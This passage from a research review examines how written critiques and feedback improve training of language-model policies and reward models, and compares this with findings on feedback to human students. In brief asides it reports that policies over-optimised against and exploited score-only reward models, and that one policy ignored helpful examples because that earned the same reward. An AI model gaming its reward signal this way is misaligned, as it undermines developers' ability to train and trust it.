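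In the first method, self-distillation, the policy learns to give its revised answer straight away. Each revision gets a number:

signal = reward for the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Training then makes the revision more or less likely as a response to the original question, without the critique. Suppose all eight first attempts at a problem fail and all eight revisions succeed. The first attempts average 0, so every revision gets +1. The usual group method subtracts the revisions' own average, which would give every revision 0 even though all the critiques worked. Under Song and colleagues' rule, the training signal fades only as the first attempts improve.

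The policy wrote these revisions with the critique in its prompt, which complicates training. The exact correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. If every token in a 500-token answer is 1% less likely without the critique, this weight is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. Weights for long answers vary so much that a few answers can dominate training. Song and colleagues got better and more stable results by leaving the correction out, although this biases the updates.

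The second method trains the policy to predict the critique. It learns from the rewards for both attempts, and also has to make the critic's actual words more probable:

objective = total reward − λ × (−log probability of the critique)

It is less obvious why this should improve first answers, since the policy never practises giving the revised answer to the original question. Song and colleagues argue that the policy uses the same internal features to answer questions and to predict critiques. When successes are rare, rewards adjust only some of these features, while critiques of failed attempts can adjust others. They prove that predicting critiques changes these other features if the critiques are varied enough, but not that the answers get better.

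### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The table shows the share of correct first attempts. In the "two attempts" column, the policy received critiques and learned from the rewards for both attempts, but used neither of the new methods.

| Task | Before training | Scores alone | Two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
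| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500, first training set | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, second training set | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

In Knights and Knaves, some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Both new methods scored more than twice as high as training on rewards alone. Putting critiques in the prompt did not help by itself, because the policy learned nothing from them that it could use on a first attempt.

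Binary Matrix is an exception to Song and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training with two attempts does little for first attempts. On this puzzle, that training raised first-attempt accuracy to 0.950 and accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so the new methods could add less than 3 points.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Predicting critiques added 4 points over the better of the two baselines with one training set and 6 with the other. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the best result was 0.088, compared with 0.058 for scores alone, or about one more correct answer per attempt at the whole test. Song and colleagues suggest that the puzzles benefited more because their test problems were more like the training problems. In story writing, a language-model judge gave self-distillation 8.80 out of 10, compared with 8.40 for predicting critiques and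 6.83 for scores alone.

The policy wrote no critique before answering the test questions, so the extra-computation objection does not apply to these results in the same way. A second attempt during training might still help, regardless of what the critique contained. To check this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. The policy still made two attempts, but self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered.

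In one Shortest Path problem, the policy had concluded that no route existed. The critic's reply listed every square on a route from the start to the destination, so the policy only had to turn the squares into moves. This critique was almost a worked example, so the information view can explain why it helped.

Song and colleagues did not run the correct-or-incorrect test on the method most like explaining, which predicts critiques. They did test whether the policy could use what it had learned to criticise its own work. It wrote up to five rounds of critiques and revisions on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, and improved more than policies trained only on rewards over the same number of rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

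### Going back over an answer with the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a version that does not need a second answer. After the feedback arrives, the policy processes its original answer again and recalculates how likely it would be to write each token:

signal for a token = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

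In their example, the policy has to write a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Its code sets the end of the range to n + 1, and Python stops one number before the end, so the list includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The signal for that token is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, while most other tokens get a signal near zero. A verdict alone would have given every token in the program the same signal.

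On a set of programming contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with rewards alone. With this method, it needed a quarter as many attempts to reach 41.2%. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests from running the code. If the model had solved the same problem on another attempt, it also received that solution. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only its own solutions, and 48.3% with both.

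Some of the gain comes from giving each token its own signal. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the signals over each answer, so that every token in it got the same number, the policy did worse than with separate signals but still better than with rewards alone. The feedback therefore helped even when it did not locate the mistake.

The researchers also compared the methods over equal training time, on science questions and tasks that required software tools. Neither had written feedback, so the policy compared its failed attempts with its successful ones. After five hours, self-distillation was ahead in seven of ten comparisons. Its answers were less than a third as long on average, so longer reasoning at test time can't explain the gains. But the method depends on the policy's ability to find its own mistakes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with rewards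 alone.

### How close this comes to self-explanation

A student who explains a worked example has to find the reasons herself, whereas a policy that learns to predict critiques is trained on the critic's reasons. Training corrects each word it gets wrong. The policy is most like a student who guesses what her teacher will write on her homework and then reads the comment, so she both practises explaining and receives an explanation.

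With students, researchers can separate the effect of producing an explanation from the effect of reading one by giving one group the teacher's explanation to read. The "two attempts" policy resembles that group because it had critiques in its prompt and did not have to predict them. But students remember some of what they read, whereas text in a prompt has no lasting effect on a model unless training changes its parameters. The gap between 0.352 and 0.880 on Knights and Knaves therefore overstates the benefit of producing an explanation.

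Lombrozo also describes a 2022 experiment in which artificial agents learned tasks that required reasoning about relations and causes. Agents that learned to predict explanations along with the solutions did better than agents that received explanations as input. They also relied less on features that were easy to notice but misleading. As with students, having to produce the explanation seems to have helped, although here the researchers supplied the explanations that the agents had to predict.

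The 4-billion-parameter story judge comes closer to self-explanation. Its most successful training had it write its own reasons and reinforced those that ended in the right verdict. But judges that wrote no reasons also improved substantially when they trained on the same kind of labels, so explaining could account only for the remaining gap between the two kinds of judge.

The check on these explanations is also weaker than the one a student can use. Cascade keeps a new rule only if the rule lets it derive a whole line of a physics example, which a wrong rule will rarely do by luck. A story judge only has to pick the right story out of two, so many of the reasons that training reinforces may be wrong.

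## What reward models gained from written feedback

A reward model that only reads critiques is a simpler case than one that writes its own. If researchers keep the answers and labels the same and add critiques from another source, any change in accuracy should come from the critiques. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024, with models that are now several generations old.

### The same 5,000 pairs with and without critiques

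The data were 5,000 conversations with a chatbot, each with two possible replies. One person judged each pair and rated the better reply only "slightly better" in 86.6% of cases. A language model then wrote a short paragraph about each reply. Its input included the conversation and that one reply but not the label, so the paragraph couldn't reveal which reply the person had preferred.

One user asked for ways to use a paperclip, and the preferred reply included holding papers together, marking pages and repairing torn clothing. Cohere's model Command R+ described the list as creative and practical. GPT-4 Turbo criticised it for lacking depth and omitting uses such as pressing the reset button on an electronic device.

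Ye and colleagues tried six critics and three starting points for the reward model. Two of the starting points were base models, trained only to predict text. The third, Command R, came from the larger base model, and Cohere had already trained it on a large amount of preference data. The table shows the share of RewardBench's pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, counting every pair equally.

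| Critic | LLaMA 2 base (7 billion parameters) | Command base (35 billion) | Command R (35 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 62.9% | 77.8% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat, 7 billion | 44.6% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Command R | 55.8% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Mixtral | 59.7% | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat, 70 billion | 58.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

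GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised both base models' accuracy by about 12 points, while the weakest critic's critiques lowered the smaller one's accuracy by almost 9 points. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques made little difference to Command R, and those from the other critics lowered its accuracy by 4 to 12 points. On a second test, each of the six critics' critiques lowered Command R's accuracy, from 63% to between 51% and 55%.

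Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had less to gain from critiques because it had already learned much about preferences. This fits the results, since even with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, the base model did not quite reach the accuracy that Command R had without any. Critiques may therefore make up for some of the preference data a model has not yet seen, much as worked examples help students who don't yet know the method.

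### How one critique came to be worth 40 pairs

Ye and colleagues measured how many labels critiques save. They trained the Command base model on up to 200,000 pairs without critiques and checked how many it needed to match the same model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

| Critic for the 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed to match | Plain pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA 2 Chat, 70 billion | about 62,000 | 12 |
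| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The figure of 40 is 200,000 divided by 5,000, so it applies only to the best critic. The paper's introduction describes it as the value of one critique, but each pair came with two critiques, so one critique was worth about 20 pairs.

The benefit of critiques also shrank as the data grew. When Command R+ wrote 400,000 critiques to cover all 200,000 pairs, the reward model was only about as accurate as the one trained without them, although it still did better on trick questions.

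Training on 90,000 plain pairs and training on 5,000 pairs with critiques produced similar overall accuracy, partly by improving different abilities. With 5,000 plain pairs, the Command base model got only 25% of the easy chat questions right, far worse than guessing. More data eventually raised this to 91%, which by itself adds about 8 points to overall accuracy. Adding Command R+'s critiques to the 5,000 pairs left easy chat at 31% but improved reasoning from 72% to 81%.

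### Critiques during the test

Ye and colleagues gave the reward model critiques during testing as well as training. A developer who used it to train a policy would therefore need the critic to comment on every answer the policy wrote, which could mean 100,000 critiques or more. The method saves human labels, but the reward model may never learn to judge well without critiques. Testing it without them would have shown how much it had learned.

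The critic had no private information about the answers. If a program contains a bug, both the critic and the reward model receive the code. The critique helps either because it contains knowledge the reward model lacks, or because it identifies a bug that the reward model may be unable to find when scoring in a single pass. With GPT-4 Turbo as critic, the smaller base model improved by 20 points on reasoning and by no more than 6 in any other category, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Self-explanation can't account for the gain, because these reward models generated no text.

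### Copying a stronger model

A sceptic could say the reward model was simply copying a better judge. If GPT-4 Turbo's paragraph has a negative tone, the reward model can give a low score based on the tone alone. GPT-4 Turbo's own scores would then be as useful as its written feedback.

Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each answer from 0 to 10, either straight away or after writing a critique. They compared its accuracy with that of a reward model that read the critiques Command R+ wrote.

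| Judge | Easy chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, score only | 55% | 28% | 67% | 7% |
| Command R+, critique then score | 57% | 36% | 73% | 37% |
| Command base reward model with Command R+'s critiques | 31% | 71% | 62% | 81% |

The reward model did far better than its critic, Command R+, on the two harder categories, so it can't have been copying the critic's scores. But the comparison is unfair to Command R+ because it often gave both answers the same score, and the researchers counted every tie as a mistake. If all its mistakes after writing a critique had been ties, and a coin toss had settled each one, it would have scored about 68% in both categories. The reward model would still be well ahead on reasoning but only slightly ahead on trick questions. Command R+ might also have done better if it had compared the two answers side by side.

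Even if the reward model did not copy scores, it could still have benefited from the critic's knowledge. In one entry in the first table, Command R was both critic and reward model. Its critiques raised the accuracy of its base model by 4 points but lowered its own by 4. We would expect this if critiques help mainly by supplying knowledge that the reward model lacks, but it isn't conclusive, since stronger critics did not help Command R either.

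In an early trial, reward models were slightly more accurate with a small number of critiques written by people than with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, so the gains don't seem to depend on machine-written critiques. But Ye and colleagues never used their reward models to train a policy, and even their best results were well below those of the leading reward models, which by October 2024 scored above 85% in all four categories.

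### Learning an expert's taste in stories

Ye and Benton (a different Ye) did train policies. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned a first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a long critique of each output and then scored the output out of 100. The reward model began as a copy of the policy, so it was no better at judging outputs than the model it was training.

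Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of this gain each cheaper method achieved:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

In the simplest method, the untrained reward model graded with the expert's instructions. In the second, the expert model read ten outputs with both models' gradings, then wrote a rubric for the reward model's prompt to bring the two sets of gradings closer together. The third method fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce the expert's full written gradings.

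| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in expert gradings | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reward model | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rubric in the prompt | up to 35% | 50-fold | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning on fewer gradings | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuning on more gradings | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | smaller |

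The 50-fold saving compares about 3,000 expert gradings with the 100,000 or so used in direct training, but the rubric raised story scores by only about 14 points, while direct training raised them by 39. Direct training must have passed 14 points well before it finished, so the saving at equal quality is less than 50-fold. The threefold saving is a fairer measure because both methods closed the whole gap in that comparison.

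Rubrics did not help with research plans, where the untrained reward model recovered slightly more of the gap without one. Most of the expert gradings in this method were not used to learn from written feedback. Each rubric for stories drew on ten critiques, but choosing the best rubrics took 800 scored stories, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. The total of 3,000 gradings is therefore a poor measure of how many critiques the reward model needed.

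Fine-tuning worked better but was slow to start. After a small number of gradings, the reward model for stories agreed with the expert less than it had before training, and reversing this took thousands of gradings. A student, by contrast, can often use a single comment on her next attempt. Ye and Benton also tried using the feedback to improve the policy's instructions without training the policy. This did nothing for stories and recovered 25% of the gap for research plans.

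### Scores without words, and words without scores

The most direct test of the written feedback used the story task. Ye and Benton took as many expert gradings as in their largest fine-tuning run, 20,000 at the start and 10,000 at each update, but kept only the scores. The resulting reward model was much easier to exploit, and the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. With the full gradings, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates and eventually closed the whole gap.

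They also tried the reverse, keeping the words and discarding the scores:

1. The expert wrote feedback on a story.
2. The reward model read the feedback and graded the story in its own words.
3. The researchers threw out any grading that mentioned the feedback.
4. They trained the reward model to write the remaining gradings from the story alone.

Showing the reward model only the critiques recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as showing it the scores too. The scores seem to have been redundant given the critiques, perhaps because a critique that calls a plot incoherent already implies a low score. The critiques, however, added information even when the reward model had the scores. Both results support the information explanation.

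The results give less support to self-explanation, because the reward model that learned from gradings in its own words did no better than one that imitated the same number of the expert's gradings word for word. If rewording an explanation helps a model learn, the benefit was too small to detect here.

Besides learning from different feedback, the reward models differed in another important way. The one trained on scores produced a number in a single pass, while the others reasoned in writing first. A better control would write out its reasoning but learn only from scores. Raychev and colleagues trained story judges that come close to this. Those judges learned to reason from verdicts alone, and they did not train better policies than judges that answered straight away. Together, the two studies suggest that the gains came from the expert's words rather than from writing before scoring.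 They used different models and tests, though, so a single experiment with all three kinds of reward model would be more convincing.

Ye and Benton chose outputs for feedback where the reward model's scores varied most, or differed most from the expert's, and found no advantage over choosing at random. This counts against the information explanation, which predicts that feedback teaches more when it covers outputs that are hard for the reward model to judge. However, they tested this only with prompts, which had room for just five to ten critiques.

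The expert's comments on later stories mattered. A reward model trained only on feedback about the original policy's stories could not close the whole gap when used to train a fresh policy, but reward models from the next two rounds could.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks and without human experts. The expert model that taught the reward model also judged the final stories, so the policy could have learned the expert's quirks. The expert was instructed, for example, to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. These instructions can't explain most of the gain, because the untrained reward model followed them too and recovered only 8% of the gap. Since the method is meant to copy the expert, the sceptic's question here is whether a reward model could learn as much from people, who write less and are less consistent than Claude.

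### A game with human teachers

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues let human teachers write whatever they liked. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values, and after every round the teacher sent comments by chat. The researchers built programs that worked out the values from the comments, a small version of a reward model's job.

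The programs had to decide what a comment referred to. "Good job" refers to everything the robot has just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "pink squares are good" to pink squares wherever they are. Two of the three programs then looked for values that fitted the tone of the comments:

tone of comment ≈ sum of (share of each kind of shape in what the comment refers to × value of that kind)

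Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and two yellow circles. The program takes "Good job" to mean that the average value of these five objects is high, so it gives yellow circles some of the credit, even if they lost points. If the feedback is "Pink squares are good", the program gives all the credit to pink squares.

The best program earned 58.2% of the maximum score when it learned only from descriptions like this, 50.4% when it learned only from praise and criticism, and 31.7% when it learned only from comments about what the robot should have done. Sumers and colleagues did not test feedback that was only a score, so praise and criticism are the closest comparison. The result favours the information explanation, and the program had no stronger model to copy.

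The programs also differed in how well they used the feedback. With live teachers, the best program averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their own scores. A more literal program averaged 34.7%. The best program treated any shape the teacher left out as unimportant, and a bare "pink circles" as a recommendation. These assumptions worked in a game with nine kinds of shape, but in ordinary text it is much harder to know what a critic means by leaving something out.

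### Human critiques at a larger scale

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a way to train policies on a small amount of human-written feedback that they don't need at test time. Wang and colleagues did something similar for reward models, after finding that these models often reach the right verdict through a flawed critique. They used about 164,000 preference pairs, of which about 36,000 had human critiques. The reward model wrote a critique and a verdict, and received a bonus if the verdict was right and the critique made the same main points as the human one. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicted the bonus.

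Without the bonus, accuracy fell on all seven tests. The paper reports an average loss of 3.2 points, but the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, not the stated 64.8%, so the actual loss was 1.9 points. The bonus made more difference to policies. In comparisons by four language models, the policy trained with the bonus beat the one trained without it 52% of the time, lost 39% of the time and tied the rest.

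In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested this method again on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. They also tried a method of their own, in which a helper model turns each comparison into a checklist of one to five points that a good critique should cover. The helper learns to write checklists from the human critiques, and marks each point in the reward model's critique as correct, missing or wrong. The critique's score is:

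2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique with two points correct, one missing and one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The reward model receives this score as a bonus when its verdict is right. If all its verdicts on a pair are wrong, it gets the marked checklist and one more try. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy on seven tests taken without the helper.

| Training | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Gemma, 12 billion parameters |
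|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts and Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| Verdicts and checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The earlier bonus made almost no difference in this test, and imitating human critiques made the smaller model worse. Only the checklists clearly did better than verdicts alone, by about 3 points. A policy trained with the checklist-trained reward model also followed instructions better, scoring 87.1% on a test, compared with 83.7% for one whose reward model had learned from verdicts alone.

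Li and colleagues then removed parts of their method from the Gemma model. Dropping the bonus lowered its score by about 2 points, and dropping the extra attempt lowered it by about 1. The extra attempt most resembles sparing a learner a search, so most of the benefit seems to come from the information in the checklists. When the researchers used checklists only for the pairs with human critiques, accuracy was no higher than with verdicts alone. The human critiques were useful mainly because the helper could apply what it learned from them to the other 48,000 pairs.

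Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all the pairs and labels the same. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, which is good evidence that the critiques added something beyond the labels. But a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned the critiques into checklists and marked the examples that the helper learned from. Each additional critique therefore also added more of that model's judgement, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the human feedback.

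## How the quality and content of feedback change the gain

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, critiques could make a reward model more or less accurate, depending on the quality of the critic. Quality includes at least four properties: accuracy, specificity, relevance and whether the feedback explains the mistake. Suppose the algebra student has again turned 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12. Her teacher might write "you should have added the 2", which is inaccurate, or "watch your brackets", which is accurate but not specific. "Divide both sides by 3, not just one" is accurate and specific but irrelevant, because she did that correctly. "x = 6" gives away the answer without explaining the mistake.

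The three explanations imply different things about these properties. If comments help by carrying information, an accurate comment should help more the more specific it is, and should never do harm, because the learner can ignore it. If they help by reducing search, extra detail should be useful only where the learner would otherwise have had to search for the next step. If they help by prompting self-explanation, a comment could be too complete, because it may spare the learner work she would have learned from. These are inferences, since none of the explanations specifies how to word a comment.

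### Feedback that lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, reviewed experiments in which people were told how well they had done. According to Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, the review covered 131 studies with over 12,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.38, but about a third of the effects were negative. Although chance will explain some of these, especially in small studies, a third is hard to reconcile with the idea that a learner can always ignore a comment and be no worse off.

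Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback shifts a student's attention among the task (which terms does the 3 multiply?), her effort (should I try harder?) and herself (am I bad at maths?). Their results suggest that feedback works less well as attention moves closer to the self, so a mark of 3 out of 10 could be accurate and still do harm. They also found that the effects depend on features of the task that researchers poorly understand, so a teacher can't use the theory to predict which comments will backfire.

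Wisniewski and colleagues combined 994 effects from 435 studies. After removing 35 extreme values, they found an average effect of 0.48. They also sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback contained.

| Type of feedback | Average effect (d) | Confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards or punishments | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 39 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, or the correct answer | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 238 |
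| High-information: the above, plus help with monitoring one's own learning | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 42 |

They conclude that feedback is more effective the more information it contains. The trend is clear, but the categories don't cleanly separate verdicts from critiques. Corrective feedback includes bare verdicts as well as correct answers, and the most informative category adds advice on managing attention, emotions or motivation, which a critique of a line of algebra would rarely contain.

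Effects also varied within each type of feedback, and real differences between studies accounted for 69% to 81% of that variation. If the studies counted about equally and their true effects followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the true effects of corrective feedback would be negative, compared with about one in fifty for high-information feedback. Some of the averages are probably too high. Studies that only tested one group before and after feedback found an average effect of 0.63, compared with 0.42 for studies with a control group, and journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations.

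### Specificity

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques with three levels of detail. After they had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards alone, it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They showed the model these failed solutions with a critique and asked it to revise them.

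| Critique | Revisions counted as valid | Failed questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.09% | 7.05% |
| The same, with the correct answer | 1.98% | 6.88% |
| A step-by-step evaluation by another model | 36.47% | 55.37% |

The step-by-step critiques led to about eight times as many solved questions as the verdict did, whereas adding the correct answer made no difference. The number of bits in a piece of feedback is a poor guide to its value. An answer such as 7/25 rules out almost every other number, but it doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The search explanation would predict this result, which also fits the theory that Zhang and colleagues adapt from Xu and colleagues. In that theory, feedback makes a problem much easier when it narrows down the steps.

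The second row is odd, though, because the model could have raised its score by copying the answer. Either it did not use the answer, or the researchers did not count solutions that merely repeated it. The experiment also had no condition in which the model retried without feedback, so further attempts alone might account for the 7%. The critic could also work out correct steps and include them, so the last row may reflect a partial solution as well as a more specific diagnosis. Song and colleagues' test, which replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict, had the same limitation.

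Research on students also finds that feedback explaining what went wrong helps more than feedback that gives only a verdict or only the correct answer. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 40 studies in which feedback with explanations had a much larger effect than either.

Longer comments are not always more specific, and Shute warned that length can overwhelm students. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) studied comments that language models wrote on students' incorrect programs in a web development course. After longer comments, students were less likely to get the next submission right, needed more attempts and took longer to resubmit. But programs with several mistakes tend to get longer comments and also take longer to fix, so the length may not have caused the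 worse results. Mihaylova and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest an experiment that limits comment length.

The format of a comment may matter less than its content. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compared long general comments, short hints about a single issue and short diagnoses. Students solved about the same share of the assignments with each type of comment as they did with only the compiler's error messages.

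### Accuracy

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) followed 215 students on a Python course. When a student's program failed, a small OpenAI model supplied either a written hint or a test case, meaning an input and the output the program should produce. Other students saw only which of the course's fixed tests they had passed.

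Only 66% of the test cases were valid. In another 24%, the instructor's own solution also failed, so the "correct" output was wrong. The remaining 10% did not expose any mistake. The hints were much better. Another OpenAI model judged 92.5% of a sample of them helpful and only 2% incorrect.

Students who received hints were more likely to solve the problem eventually, with an odds ratio of 2.33. If 80% of students would have succeeded without help, about 90% would succeed with hints. Test cases brought no reliable advantage, and errors in them don't seem to fully explain this. Students scored higher after valid test cases than after invalid ones, but even valid ones did not reduce the number of further attempts, perhaps because beginners don't know how to work back from a failed test to a mistake. Heickal and Lan assigned the feedback at random but treat all their results as associations,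 because only students with failing programs received any.

The figure of 92.5% may also be too high. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) had three researchers and a language model score the same comments on students' answers, and the model rated its own comments more highly than the researchers did. A model that misses the same errors as the critic cannot reliably check the critic's accuracy.

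Teachers can do the checking instead. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), Lu, Ju and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 354 economics students, in which some teaching assistants saw a language model's suggestions before commenting on an essay. The assistants could keep, edit or discard the suggestions, and they corrected 12% of the model's judgements. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) compares the improvement in students' revisions to a move from the 50th to the 70th percentile, or about half a standard deviation. This comparison covers only the essay that received the comments, so it doesn't show whether students' next essays improved.

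*AI and learning*, an article in the University of Vienna's magazine *Rudolphina*, describes initial results in which students could still learn from faulty AI feedback as long as they noticed the mistakes. Noticing mistakes is hard for novices, who need feedback because they can't yet tell a right step from a wrong one.

A policy can tolerate inaccurate critiques more easily than a reward model can. Zhang and colleagues count only 60% of their step-by-step critiques as valid, yet the model used the critiques to solve more than half of the questions it had been failing. In their training method, Critique-GRPO, a bad critique usually leads to a wrong revision, which the reward system marks as wrong, so the policy rarely learns to imitate it. Ye and colleagues' reward models had no such filter, because they took the critique as input and had only the preference label to indicate its quality.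 Accuracy matters in both settings, but it matters more when the learner cannot test a critique before learning from it.

Accurate critiques can fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, at least about 39% of the valid critiques did not lead to a valid revision. The model may not have used these critiques, or it may have recognized the mistakes but been unable to fix them.

### Relevance to the learner's own mistake

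A teacher can write one model answer for a whole class or comment on each student's work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Kinder and colleagues compared the two. They asked 269 trainee teachers to judge a colleague's recommendation and justify their decision. One group then received GPT-4's comments on their own paragraphs. The other received an expert's text that gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. On a new case, the trainees who had received personal comments justified their decisions slightly better than those who had received the shared text, but the type of feedback explained less than 2% of the variation. They were no better at reaching the right decision.

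Students can also study other people's mistakes. To use an erroneous example, a teacher might show 3(x − 2) = 12 followed by 3x − 2 = 12 and ask the class what went wrong. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving. The average effect was only g = 0.136, which would put the average student who studied erroneous examples ahead of about 55% of the comparison group.

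The examples helped more when students had to explain the mistake or received an explanation of it. A student who doesn't make that mistake has little to correct, and one who does may not recognise it as her own until someone explains why the line is wrong. An explanation apparently helped whether it came from the student or from someone else, much as Wittwer and Renkl found with worked examples in general.

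Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with policies in *LANPO*. While training a Qwen model on mathematics, they put correct solutions to other problems in its prompt. Neither random problems nor similar ones improved on training with rewards alone. The policy often answered without using the examples, which was simpler and earned the same reward. Yet examples of this kind had improved a model's answers when the researchers added them only at test time, so text that helps a model answer a question does not necessarily help it learn.

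Li and colleagues then used only solutions to closely related problems, condensed them into general principles and common pitfalls, and prompted the policy to analyse this advice before answering. On four mathematics tests with no examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 44.7%, compared with 42.8% for rewards alone. A 14-billion-parameter policy reached 64.9%, compared with 62.3%. These gains are small, and the researchers don't show how much came from using closely related problems and how much from condensing the solutions.

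Students and policies both seem to learn little from someone else's solution or mistake unless something connects it to their own work. The evidence that feedback has to address the learner's own attempt is weaker, at least for students, because the expert's text did well in the trial by Kinder and colleagues.

### How much of the answer to give away

Giving students the answer saves them from having to find it but may leave them nothing to work out. Cao and colleagues tested this trade-off with 199 college students learning when to combine words with pictures in teaching materials. After each response, one group immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. The other group first received encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling.

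The students who saw the answer at once scored 11.24 out of 20 on the final test, and those who received hints first scored 10.40 (p = 0.02), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups spent about half an hour on the tasks. The students with hints reported more mental effort and felt more encouraged and independent, despite their lower scores.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that learners need to do the explaining themselves. Students who answered correctly at the first attempt received an explanation only if they were in the group that always saw the answer. In the other group, they received praise and some advice for further study. The groups differed in how many explanations they read, as well as in when the answer appeared. The final test also repeated the questions from the first test and came straight after the lesson, which may favour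 students who have just read the answers.

In *The Right Kind of Help*, Ghosh and Gotovos (2025) gave 398 pupils aged roughly 9 to 13 programming puzzles with one of three kinds of help: a recommended change to their code, a quiz based on such a change, or a quiz about planning. All three helped the pupils during practice, compared with no feedback. When the pupils later tried harder puzzles without help, those who had taken quizzes tended to do better on the unfamiliar ones. This fits the self-explanation view, because a quiz makes pupils choose the change themselves, but Ghosh and Gotovos describe the advantage only as a consistent trend.

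Other trials show why researchers need to test students after the help has gone. Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise three:

| Trial | With machine-written feedback | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 257 programming students | Higher scores and less time stuck | Almost all the benefits disappeared |
| Pankiewicz and Baker, 248 programming students | Less confusion and frustration, by students' own reports | No significant difference in scores, but students finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
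| Meyer and colleagues, 459 students writing essays in English | Better revisions (d = 0.19) | No significant difference on a new essay (d = 0.13) |

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that students learned nothing, and students in the second trial did work faster. But better performance with feedback predicted later scores poorly. Large average effects in this field also call for caution. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, so studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

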